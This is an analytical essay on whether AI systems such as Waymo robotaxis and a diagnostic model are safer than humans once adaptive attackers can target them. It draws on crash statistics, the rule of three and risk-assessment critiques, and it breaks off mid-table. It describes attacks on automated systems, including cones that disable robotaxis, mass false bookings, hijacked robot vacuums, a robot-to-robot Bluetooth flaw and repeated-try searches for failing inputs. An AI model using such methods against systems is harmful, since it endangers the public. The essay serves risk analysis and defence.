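# Claims that an AI system is safer than humans on average, when attackers can target it

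## The claim of safety on average, and the terms needed to test it

Developers of AI systems that take over dangerous work, and policymakers who support them, often defend a system by comparing it with the people it would replace. Human drivers, doctors and pilots make fatal mistakes. The defenders conclude that society should use a machine if it kills fewer people over the same amount of work, even though it will still kill some. This is the aggregate net-safety argument, and its most developed form concerns driverless cars. The argument is harder to make when people can attack the system on purpose, because an attacker can study the cars, pick the place and time, and use one flaw against thousands of identical vehicles.

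For driverless cars, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human drivers cause harm at some rate *h*, for instance deaths per million miles, in a stated set of conditions.
2. The automated system has caused harm at a rate *s* in comparable conditions.
3. Since *s* is smaller than *h*, moving *M* million miles of travel from human drivers to the system would prevent about (*h* − *s*) × *M* deaths.
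4. Society should deploy a system that lowers total deaths.
5. Therefore society should deploy this one.

Safety engineers use the term "positive risk balance" for the condition in premise 3, that the automated vehicle causes less harm overall than comparable human driving. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace the idea to a 2017 German government ethics commission and define it a little more loosely, as a computer driver being no less safe than a human one. Most people who use the term count only deaths. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, would also count major and minor injuries, and perhaps property damage.

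A fair test needs a comparable human baseline. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest, so a careless choice of baseline can show a large safety gain where none exists. They also describe a "risk subsidy." Suppose a fleet of automated cars has 10% fewer deaths than the national average, entirely because of automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Even so, the computer driver might be more dangerous than a person driving the same car.

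### The argument in public debate

In late 2025 a neurosurgeon argued for driverless cars in a *New York Times* op-ed, which the security technologist Bruce Schneier quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*. The surgeon compared the cars to a drug so effective that doctors stop the trial early because they can no longer justify giving anyone a placebo, and pointed to more than 39,000 US road deaths in the previous year. In Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the surgeon later recalled calling resistance to the cars an ethical failure that was causing deaths. Zipper (2026), a more sceptical transport writer, spelled out what this implies for regulators: if robotaxis save lives, rules that slow them down kill people.

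Arthur Rizer, of the conservative think tank R Street Institute, applied the same reasoning to hacking. A press report reproduced in R Street Institute's *Automated Vehicles Will Present New Challenges for Criminal Enforcement* quotes him as calling the criminal and terrorist threat "minute compared to the lives that we will save just from reducing traffic accidents." The reporter largely agreed, provided that automation prevents a significant portion of the roughly 40,000 deaths a year. Rizer may well be right, but his comparison needs estimates of how often attacks would happen and how many people each would kill, and he gives neither. Robert Samuelson took the opposite view in a 2017 column in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, arguing that the real threat from driverless cars is cyberwarfare by terrorists or hostile states. A co-author of another R Street paper was more guarded in Brookings'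 *To handle driverless cars, cybersecurity regulation needs a software update*, writing that the cars could save tens of thousands of lives a year but also carry a risk of cyberattack that older cars did not.

The best-known quantitative version of the argument is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND. They modelled 500 possible futures, two of which appear in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). In one, cars 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every future they examined, mainly because the cars save lives during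 the years that would otherwise be spent waiting, and driving them provides experience that helps improve them.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) lists the inputs to the underlying model as the growth of travel, the changing safety of ordinary cars, the timing and extent of adoption, the effect of automation on demand for travel, the safety of automated cars at first and over time, and how far owners can upgrade them. Attack is not on the list. A user could enter a worse safety figure to account for attacks, but would have to get that figure from elsewhere. RAND mentions cybersecurity only in a list of issues other than safety, alongside liability and insurance. Koopman and Wagner point out a related simplification, which is that the model treats the safety of the cars at introduction as exactly known.

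Leaving out attacks does not by itself overturn the RAND result. Attackers could strike in 2050 under either policy, though early introduction adds twenty years of exposure. Still, the gap of 520,000 lives between the two futures assumes either that attacks kill nobody or that a guess at how many people they kill is already included. Kalra thought the right moment for introduction probably lay between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", and also warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry. A successful attack could set off the same backlash.

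### The hidden premise

Premise 3 uses the rate *s*, measured over miles that the cars have already driven, to predict lives saved over miles that they have yet to drive. This prediction needs the further premise that future harm will arise under the same conditions as the measured harm. A co-author of the computer scientist Bev Littlewood wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, that inference from miles driven works "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used".

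Ordinary operation already makes that assumption less reliable. Koopman observes in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that every software update, equipment change and move into a new area can weaken the predictive value of past data. Attacks make the assumption less reliable still. Let *a* be the deaths per million miles that attackers will cause beyond any already in the record. The system is safer than human drivers only if *s* + *a* is less than *h*, and a period with few attacks gives an estimate of *a* only if attackers keep behaving as they did then. The surgeon's comparison with a drug trial fails here, because doctors can generalise from a trial they stop early only when later patients resemble the earlier ones and nobody is studying the drug to make it fail.

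### Terms for accidents, attacks and risk

An accident is unintended harm, and an attack is deliberate harm. The same flaw can allow either. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, a letter to US senators, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2026) recalls that a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet in 2023. Smith assumed that every company would then give its cars some way to see or hear beneath themselves. Cars operated by Waymo, which runs a large US robotaxi service, later killed a cat and a dog in circumstances that suggested Waymo had not done so. Smith wrote that the next thing under the car could be a child or a bomb. Past collisions with animals may help to predict future collisions, but not when someone will plant a bomb.

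An adaptive attacker studies a system and its defences, then changes method or target in response. Suppose a person covers a stop sign so that robotaxis drive into a junction without stopping, and the company then stores the position of every stop sign in its maps. An adaptive attacker tests the updated cars and switches to something the maps cannot contain, such as a forged sign at temporary roadworks. A fallen branch can also hide a stop sign, but branches do not fall more often at the junctions where the cars are weakest.

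A system's operational profile is the mix of situations it meets in ordinary use, and its average performance is an average over that mix. Waymo's profile has been changing quickly. In August 2026 the company was operating in 15 US cities, and according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), its cars kept meeting situations they had no script for. A company changes the profile when it expands, and an attacker changes it by making a rare situation common.

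Correlated failure is the failure of many copies of a system at once because they share a flaw, a supplier or a control channel. Thousands of cars can share a flaw without all failing on the same day. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were recalled in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 came closer to causing simultaneous failure. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited. Waymo paused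 the service and directed the fleet to pull over.

No attack took place that day, but an attacker who could trigger help requests from many cars at once could fill the same queue. The year before, Koopman and Widen and a federal advisory committee had each named a large power cut as a possible cause of fleet-wide failure. Smith adds that this power cut affected part of a single city with only a couple of thousand automated cars, and that an earthquake or a mass evacuation would be far worse.

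Mean risk is expected harm per year or per mile, with every outcome weighted by its probability. Tail risk is the risk from rare outcomes with very large harm. Suppose human drivers in some region kill 150 people a year. A robotaxi fleet that replaced them would kill 50 a year in ordinary crashes, and each year there would also be a 1-in-100 chance that attackers take control of the fleet and kill 5,000. The mean is 50 + 0.01 × 5,000, or 100 deaths a year. But in 99 years out of 100, the fleet would kill 50 people, and the crash record would not show the other half of the risk. RAND's *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles* describes a tail risk of this kind when it says that tens of thousands of cars under the control of malicious hackers should give policymakers pause, even if the likelihood is small.

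Tail risk differs from uncertainty about the mean. Koopman and Wagner describe a developer whose best estimate of risk is acceptable but whose error bars include unacceptable outcomes. More driving can narrow those error bars, but the invented fleet would still have a 1-in-100 chance of disaster even if all its numbers were known exactly.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Developers need one because test mileage alone is not enough evidence before launch. Koopman and Wagner imagine a company with 100 million miles of recorded road data. The data would still miss many of the hazards that each occur about once in 100 million miles (the chance of missing any particular one is about 37% if they occur independently), and together those hazards could be common enough to undermine the safety claim. So the company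 also has to argue from its engineering methods, its monitoring after launch and its safety culture. A robotaxi's safety case might include a claim, supported by test results, that the car can handle dark traffic lights. The San Francisco power cut exposed a gap in that sort of claim. On Smith's reading, Waymo had designed for individual signal failures but had not considered somewhat wider ones. Smith argues that a credible safety case must include realistic plans for attacks as well as for failures and disasters.

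### Three different objections

Critics of the aggregate net-safety argument often conflate three complaints: that the average is wrong once attackers act, that a correct average can hide a catastrophe, and that a correct average can hide an unfair distribution of harm. Only the first two bear on whether the argument holds when there are attackers, since unfairness would be a problem even if nobody attacked a car.

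An analyst who compares the invented fleet's 50 deaths in an ordinary year with the 150 caused by human drivers underestimates the fleet's yearly mean, which is 100. That mean is still lower than 150, but if the yearly chance of the attack were 3 in 100, it would be 200, and the fleet would on average kill more people than the drivers it replaced. A critic who makes this objection accepts premise 4, that society should choose the lower total, but disputes the total. Better evidence about attacks could in principle settle that dispute.

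Evidence alone cannot settle the complaint about catastrophe. The critic grants that the mean is 100 and still refuses the fleet, because 5,000 deaths in one day are worse than the same number spread over decades. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2014) responded to the claim that overall benefits outweigh any risks, partly by saying that society may not think a net gain in safety is worth a particularly frightening risk. Goodall observed that people tend to overvalue the risk of death from a nuclear meltdown and undervalue deaths in traffic. A defender of the fleet can answer that this describes a bias, and that giving in to it would mean 50 more deaths a year on average. The two sides then disagree about premise 4 itself.

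The fairness complaint is about who bears the remaining harm. Koopman and Widen use the term risk transfer for cases where total harm falls but harm to some identifiable group rises. They argue that the public is unlikely to accept this if the group is vulnerable, such as pedestrians, children or road workers. They cite Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which may be unacceptable even though it saves 900 lives on balance. In their own harsher example, total deaths fall by half, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Koopman and Widen therefore treat positive risk balance as necessary but insufficient. Koopman would add a separate limit for each such concern, so that a large gain for passengers could not offset a new danger to pedestrians.

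## What operating records show about accidents and attacks

The best evidence on *s*, the harm rate of an automated system, comes from Waymo, because no other robotaxi company publishes how many miles its cars drive without a person in control. The latest edition of Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

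| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo gives the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, and the counts are calculated from those. The intervals come from exact Poisson limits on the counts, the method Waymo uses for its crash rates, with the human rate treated as exactly known. Even at the unfavourable end of each interval, Waymo's cars had less than a quarter of the crashes expected from human drivers.

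### The choice of human baseline

The human figures come from police crash records for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Dense districts have more crashes, so Waymo weights the human rate by where its own cars drive. It also raises the human count of injury crashes, because people fail to report about 32% of them to the police. It doesn't make this correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are. Waymo lacks the data to adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

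Waymo's percentage reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the city, mostly because the human benchmark is much higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix. Waymo's rates are similar, at 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix. The human rates are 6.71 and 1.95, so the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix.

The human baseline also includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and old cars. Waymo defends this by saying it wants to measure the effect on roads as they are. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Old cars matter because they lack the modern equipment that gives robotaxis what Koopman and Widen call a "risk subsidy". Insurance data suggest that this subsidy explains little of Waymo's advantage. In a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering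 25 million miles, the robotaxis had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general population of vehicles. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, reached a similar result with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account of each crash that companies had reported to the federal government and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the crashes met that standard. On this measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often.

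IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that the study covered about 50 million driverless miles and only 64 police-reportable crashes. The crash rate was 35% lower than for humans in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. IIHS's San Francisco figure includes crashes that damaged only property, whereas Waymo's own figure of 90% is for injuries, so the two are not directly comparable. Across all four cities, IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%.

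IIHS was much less satisfied with the data, because companies must report crashes but not mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors. Researchers also had to remove hundreds of duplicate records by hand, and Teoh and colleagues call their method unsustainable as fleets grow. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around the missing mileage by comparing the mix of crashes instead of the rate, for every driverless operator that files federal reports. Its results agree in direction with Waymo's, although this comparison cannot show that any operator crashes less often. The paper also cites an early Waymo study of 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer injury crashes. The reduction has stayed about the same while the mileage has grown nearly fortyfold.

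In the news article *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objects that Waymo's lifetime mileage is less than a hundredth of one per cent of the about 3.2 trillion miles Americans drove in 2023 alone. Waymo replies that precision depends on the number of crashes in the smaller group, just as a teacher can compare a class of 20 with a district of 1,000 or a state of 100,000 about equally well. Waymo is right about the statistics, but a precise estimate for five urban areas can still be wrong for a sixth, or for the same five under attack.

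The comparison also counts only crashes in which a Waymo car in traffic hits something or is hit. It would omit an ambulance stuck behind a stalled robotaxi or a passenger trapped by a hostile crowd, unless a collision followed.

### A comparison from medicine

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system it had announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Several AI "doctors" each propose a diagnosis, then use test results and debate to settle on one. Park Jeong-min (2026), in iNews24's *Better Than a Doctor*, reports that Microsoft tested the system on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and that the system diagnosed 83% correctly. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without them. On cases from US emergency departments, the system scored 80%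 and physicians 47%.

These gaps are large, but they support a weaker claim than Waymo's record does. The physicians were internists and general practitioners, whereas hospitals usually give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study was a simulation and did not show what would happen to patients. Microsoft and the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston plan to investigate that in a clinical study.

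Neither Park nor EconoTimes mentions a case that involved deliberate deception. Doctors do encounter it, for instance when a patient fakes pain to get opioids, and an intruder on a hospital network could alter a scan before the system reads it. A score on published case histories doesn't show how well MAI-DxO would handle either kind of deception, or whether physicians would do better.

### How much a clean record can prove

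Deaths are much rarer than injuries, and Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than the US rate at the time, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

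If a fleet's true rate is *F* deaths per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is *e*^(−*Fn*). That chance falls to 5% when *Fn* is about 3, so a fleet must drive 3/*F* miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below *F*. Waymo has almost driven that far, but the figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a man died. The crash counts because Waymo's comparison ignores fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate of *F* to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 32 times Waymo's total.

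The same calculation works for attacks, with years in place of miles. If an event has not happened in *n* years, the 95% upper bound on its frequency is about 3/*n* a year, a result known as the rule of three. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, which gives about six years of exposure. Even if nobody has taken over a robotaxi fleet in that time, the upper bound is about 3/6 a year, or one takeover every two years.

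Six years without an attack are not enough to rule out a frequency that high, though few people would guess that the true one is close to it. Much lower frequencies would also matter, because a yearly chance of 3 in 100 made the invented fleet in the previous section more dangerous than human drivers. Observers would need a hundred years without an attack to rule out that chance from the record alone.

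Waymo has thousands of cars, and for attacks on single cars, it is correct to count car-years. If 4,000 cars ran for a year and nobody hijacked one, the upper bound would be 3 hijackings per 4,000 car-years. But a fleet-wide attack exploits something that all the cars share, so a year of operation is one observation whether the fleet has 40 cars or 4,000.

### Attacks on cars and robots in service

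People have attacked driverless cars since the early trials. In 2018 the *New York Times* reported about two dozen attacks in two years on Waymo's test vans in Chandler, Arizona. People threw rocks and slashed a tyre, and one man pointed a revolver at a van with a safety driver inside. A crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown burned an empty Waymo in February 2024. In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, people set fire to at least five more. None of these attacks killed anyone.

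In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. They published the trick and encouraged others to copy it. This mild form of adaptive attack took no technical skill.

Mass false bookings exploit the dispatch system rather than the car. In 2025, San Francisco programmer Riley Walz got 50 people to order Waymos to a long dead-end street at the same time. The cars arrived, waited for passengers who never got in, and left. In response, Waymo stopped pick-ups within two blocks until morning. In Moscow in September 2022, hackers sent dozens of Yandex taxis to one address and caused a traffic jam. Those taxis had human drivers, who could at least notice something was wrong and drive off.

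Outsiders have gone further with household robots. In 2024, hackers took control of Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several US cities, drove them around their owners' homes and shouted racist abuse through the speakers. In February 2026, *The Verge* reported that a man trying to steer his own DJI vacuum cleaner with a games controller had gained access to about 7,000 others, because the company's servers accepted his credentials for all of them. He meant no harm, and a vacuum cleaner could not have done much, but the case shows that a single mistake can expose every copy of a product at once.

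Larger machines have similar weaknesses. In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a Bluetooth flaw in walking robots made by the Chinese company Unitree that could let an infected robot infect others within range. The same year Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, tested an electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong inside a disused mine, where no outside signal could reach it. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus remotely, but found no sign that it had ever done so.

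No operator or regulator appears to have reported outsiders taking over the driving of a robotaxi in public service. The best-known remote takeover of a human-driven car is still a demonstration by researchers on a Jeep, which led to a recall in 2015. Real attacks on automated vehicles have so far mostly been physical, local and cheap, and the attackers wanted to protest, play a prank or destroy property.

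### Why the attack rate can change

The rule of three assumes a constant rate of attacks, but that rate depends on attackers' tools, motives and choice of targets. The tools changed in the autumn of 2026. On 3 November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents because attackers could use AI to find and exploit old weaknesses at scale. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of weaknesses coming to light.

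Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. An analyst who looked only at confirmed attacks in early November would therefore have missed a change that was already several weeks old. On 5 December the FBI gave a similar warning, saying that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to *Newsweek*.

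Criminals had combined software that security teams use to test their own defences with cheap open AI models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC did not attribute the rise to new kinds of attack, writing that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". This is a problem for anyone who treats a lack of past attacks as evidence of safety, because a known weakness may have gone unexploited only because exploiting it took too much skilled labour. If AI does that labour, the weakness becomes dangerous even though the product hasn't changed.

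These warnings concern computer networks in general and do not show that anyone is using AI to attack robotaxis. Defenders also have the same tools. Horne said that AI was helping companies find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a single month. AI could therefore make a well-maintained fleet more or less secure overall. Still, the NCSC's view in December was that frontier AI changes the risk calculus for all organisations (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026).

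Attackers' motives can change just as fast, and for reasons unrelated to the technology. In 2025, people burned Waymos in Los Angeles as part of unrest over immigration policy, which nobody would have predicted from studying earlier attacks on robotaxis. A war could give a state a new reason to disable an enemy's transport.

Waymo's fleet has also become a bigger target. It had driven about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024, according to IIHS, and it drove more than 220 million in the following eighteen months, so over 80% of its total dates from 2025 or later. An attacker who took over the whole fleet in 2021 would have controlled relatively few cars in a few places, compared with nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026. Because attackers had much less to gain from a fleet-wide attack in several of the six years on record, those years are weak evidence about the present.

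### The case for trusting the record

Years of exposure with little serious harm are still some evidence about the risk of attack. Many people were angry enough to burn a robotaxi, but hardly any of them tried to use one to kill. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change what they want, which gives some support for expecting this pattern to continue. If most of them want money, cheaper tools should bring more theft and extortion before they bring more murder. Extortion could still be dangerous, since a criminal might stop thousands of cars in traffic to demand a ransom.

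Someone who wants to kill strangers with a vehicle can also rent a truck, as a man did in New Orleans on 1 January 2025, killing 14 people. US crash statistics generally leave out deliberate killings, so the usual human baseline *h* omits attacks, as *s* does. A fair comparison would add attacks to both figures. Robotaxis might prevent some attacks, because a passenger cannot simply steer one into a crowd. But a person with a truck is limited to one vehicle, so this argument is much stronger for attacks on the scale of New Orleans than for a takeover of a whole fleet.

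Six years without a fleet takeover are strong evidence against a rate of about one a year, but they do little to distinguish one in 20 years from one in 100. Suppose an observer starts by thinking it equally likely that takeovers happen about once a year or about once a century. Six years without one are almost 400 times more probable at the lower rate, so she should all but rule out the higher one. If she is instead choosing between once in 20 years and once in 100, six years without a takeover have a probability of 74% at the first rate and 94% at the second, which moves her from even odds to only about 56% in favour of the second. The invented fleet is still safer than human drivers if takeovers happen about once in 100 years, but if they happen once in 20, it kills an average of 300 people a year, twice as many as human drivers do.

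## Why average performance does not predict harm under attack

After six years of driverless service, the frequency of serious attacks is still uncertain. Even if it were known, a fleet's average performance would not be enough to work out the harm from attacks, because the average covers situations that arise in ordinary use, and attackers choose the situations the vehicles face.

### How an attacker changes the weights

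A system's average harm is a weighted sum. An analyst divides everything the system might meet into situations and gives each situation *i* two numbers: a weight *w*ᵢ, which is its share of ordinary use, and *d*ᵢ, the expected harm each time it arises. Then

average harm = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + *w*₃*d*₃ + …

The weights are the operational profile, and they add up to 1. An attacker who can create any situation ignores these weights and chooses the situation with the largest *d*. The harm per encounter then equals that *d*, however rarely the situation arose before the attack.

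A good average does little to limit this worst value. No term in the sum can be bigger than the whole, so *d*ᵢ can be at most the average divided by *w*ᵢ. If a car crashes on average once in a million junction crossings, it can crash at most 10 times in a million in a situation that makes up a tenth of all crossings, but it could crash every time in a situation that makes up one crossing in a million. The average sets no limit for a situation that has never arisen in ordinary use, because its weight is zero.

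An automated car can therefore be safer than human drivers on average but less safe under attack. In the invented example below, road crews put up a misleading sign by mistake at one crossing in a million, and the sign confuses the automated car far more often than it confuses people.

| Situation | Share of crossings | Human crash rate | Automated car's crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary junction | 999,999 in a million | 2 in a million | 0.5 in a million |
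| Misleading sign | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Average over all crossings | | 2.01 in a million | 1 in a million |

On average the car is half as dangerous as a human driver. Now attackers put up misleading signs at a further share *q* of crossings. Let *s* and *h* be the average rates for the car and the human, and *S* and *H* their rates at a misleading sign. The car's overall rate becomes (1 − *q*)*s* + *qS* and the human rate becomes (1 − *q*)*h* + *qH*, so the car stays safer only while

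(1 − *q*)(*h* − *s*) > *q*(*S* − *H*).

The left side is the car's advantage in ordinary use, and the right side is its disadvantage under attack. In the example, the advantage is about one crash per million crossings, and the disadvantage is 0.49 crashes per attacked crossing. The car is no longer safer than human drivers on average once attackers target about two crossings in a million.

A car that is safer than human drivers on average can become the more dangerous driver under attack only if attackers can create situations in which it does worse than a person. Waymo's comparison with human drivers cannot rule out such situations, because it is a comparison of averages.

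### Searching for a failure

Before attackers can exploit a weak spot, they have to find one. If a system fails on a proportion *p* of inputs, and an attacker tries *N* inputs at random and independently, the chance that none of them causes a failure is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to 1 − *e*^(−*pN*) when *p* is small.

If an AI system fails on 1 in 10,000 tries, an attacker who makes 10,000 tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. About 30,000 tries raise the chance to 95%, and 46,000 raise it to 99%.

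Suppose ordinary users see an average of one failure per 10,000 inputs. An attacker who finds a failing input can submit it 10,000 times and, if the failure is repeatable, cause 10,000 failures. The attacker can also use it against every copy of the system, or sell it. Making the system ten times more reliable multiplies the work of finding a failing input by ten, which is a serious obstacle if each try takes a day but a trivial one if a computer can make each try in a millisecond.

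The calculation assumes that the attacker can see whether each try worked, and that the developer neither notices the search nor fixes the flaw. Both assumptions are doubtful on a public road, where each try needs a physical sign and a passing robotaxi, and where the company can review its cars' recordings. They are much more plausible if the attacker has obtained a copy of the software or built a similar system to practise on. Attackers can also do better than random guessing by using the result of each try to choose the next. Researchers who do this have measured success rates far above a system's ordinary failure rate.

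People can be fooled too, but an attacker cannot secretly test one driver 10,000 times to find a sign that works, and that sign may not fool the next driver.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

US agencies faced a similar problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had to set priorities among a vast number of possible targets, and it turned to probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers had developed for accidents in nuclear reactors. Its usual formula was

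Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence.

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm from a successful attack. An analyst estimating *a*, the deaths that attackers will add to a robotaxi fleet's record, would naturally use the same formula.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the formula does not adjust for correlations among its three components. Suppose a depot is unguarded one night in five, and an intruder always succeeds on those nights and never on others, so the average vulnerability is 0.2. If intruders come on random nights, the formula gives the correct risk. If they watch the depot and come only when it is unguarded, every attack succeeds, and the formula gives a fifth of the true risk.

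Cox also argued that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous, that the resulting risks cannot simply be added together, and that a defender cannot determine how best to spend a budget from a list of risk scores. In Cox's view, the underlying mistake is to assign probabilities directly to the actions of intelligent opponents instead of modeling how those opponents pursue their goals with the information they have.

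The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) judged the department's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes to be near the state of the art, because they were based on extensive data and analysts had checked them against real events. For terrorism, it accepted dividing risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence as sensible, but called the product of the three "not an adequate calculation tool". The three usually depend on one another, and a choice that changes one can change the others. For example, reinforcing buildings in one city can lead terrorists to attack another, but it doesn't affect where earthquakes happen.

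### Attackers who learn from the defender

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, developed the criticism through small examples. In one, the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking carries out the third, because the defender may be ready for the top two, and the bottom two may be too unlikely to work. The attacker's use of the ranking makes it wrong, since the attacks ranked most likely now have a probability of zero.

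A ranking can also make itself come true. An attacker who doesn't know which attack would work might simply choose the one that the defender's experts rank as most likely to succeed. The top-ranked attack then happens, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate. The same ranking can therefore go with different risks, depending on how attackers choose their attacks.

Secrecy would prevent both of these problems but would not help against a patient attacker. Brown and Cox describe one who strikes only on a day when the chance of success is at least some threshold. If that chance varies evenly between 0 and 100% from day to day, its average is 50%. But an attacker who waits for a chance of at least 90% will succeed about 95% of the time, and will wait only ten days on average. The probability that an attack succeeds therefore has no definite value until the analyst specifies how patient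 the attacker is. For a robotaxi fleet, the favourable day might be one with a large power cut.

Records of past attacks have a related weakness. Brown and Cox imagine a defender with data on more than 2,000 attacks of two types. The defender sees only the bottom row of this table, but the attackers know all of it.

| Attackers | Successes with type A | Successes with type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
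| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type A looks four times as dangerous as type B only because elite attackers usually chose it. Elite attackers and other attackers each succeed about twice as often with type B. The defender relies on the overall figures and strengthens the defences against type A. If this pushes attackers towards type B, each group's success rate will roughly double, although the defender expected it to fall. Similarly, what protesters and vandals have done to robotaxis is a poor guide to what a skilled group could do with a different method.

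### Two targets and one budget

Brown and Cox's main example shows that a defender can have accurate probabilities, keep them secret and still make the wrong choice. An attacker can attack only one of two targets, A and B, which could be port cities. Both sides know that an attack would have a 30% chance of success on A and a 60% chance on B. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts deaths at either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about success, so it chooses whichever attack is more likely to succeed.

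A conventional analysis predicts an attack on B and recommends spending everything there. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60% chance that the answer is yes, and the attacker goes ahead. There is a 40% chance that the answer is no, and the attacker tries A instead, with a 30% chance of success. The expected number of lives saved is then

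- 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 if the defender protects only B;
- 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 if the defender splits the budget.

The estimates of 30% and 60% were correct. The defender was wrong to predict the attacker's choice using only the information available at the time, because the attacker would know more by the time of the attack.

The best defence depends on how much the attacker can learn. The following table shows expected deaths in three cases, based on Brown and Cox's assumptions. In the third, the attacker can investigate both targets and prefers A if both attacks would work.

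| What the attacker can investigate | Protect only A | Protect only B | Protect both lightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither target | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
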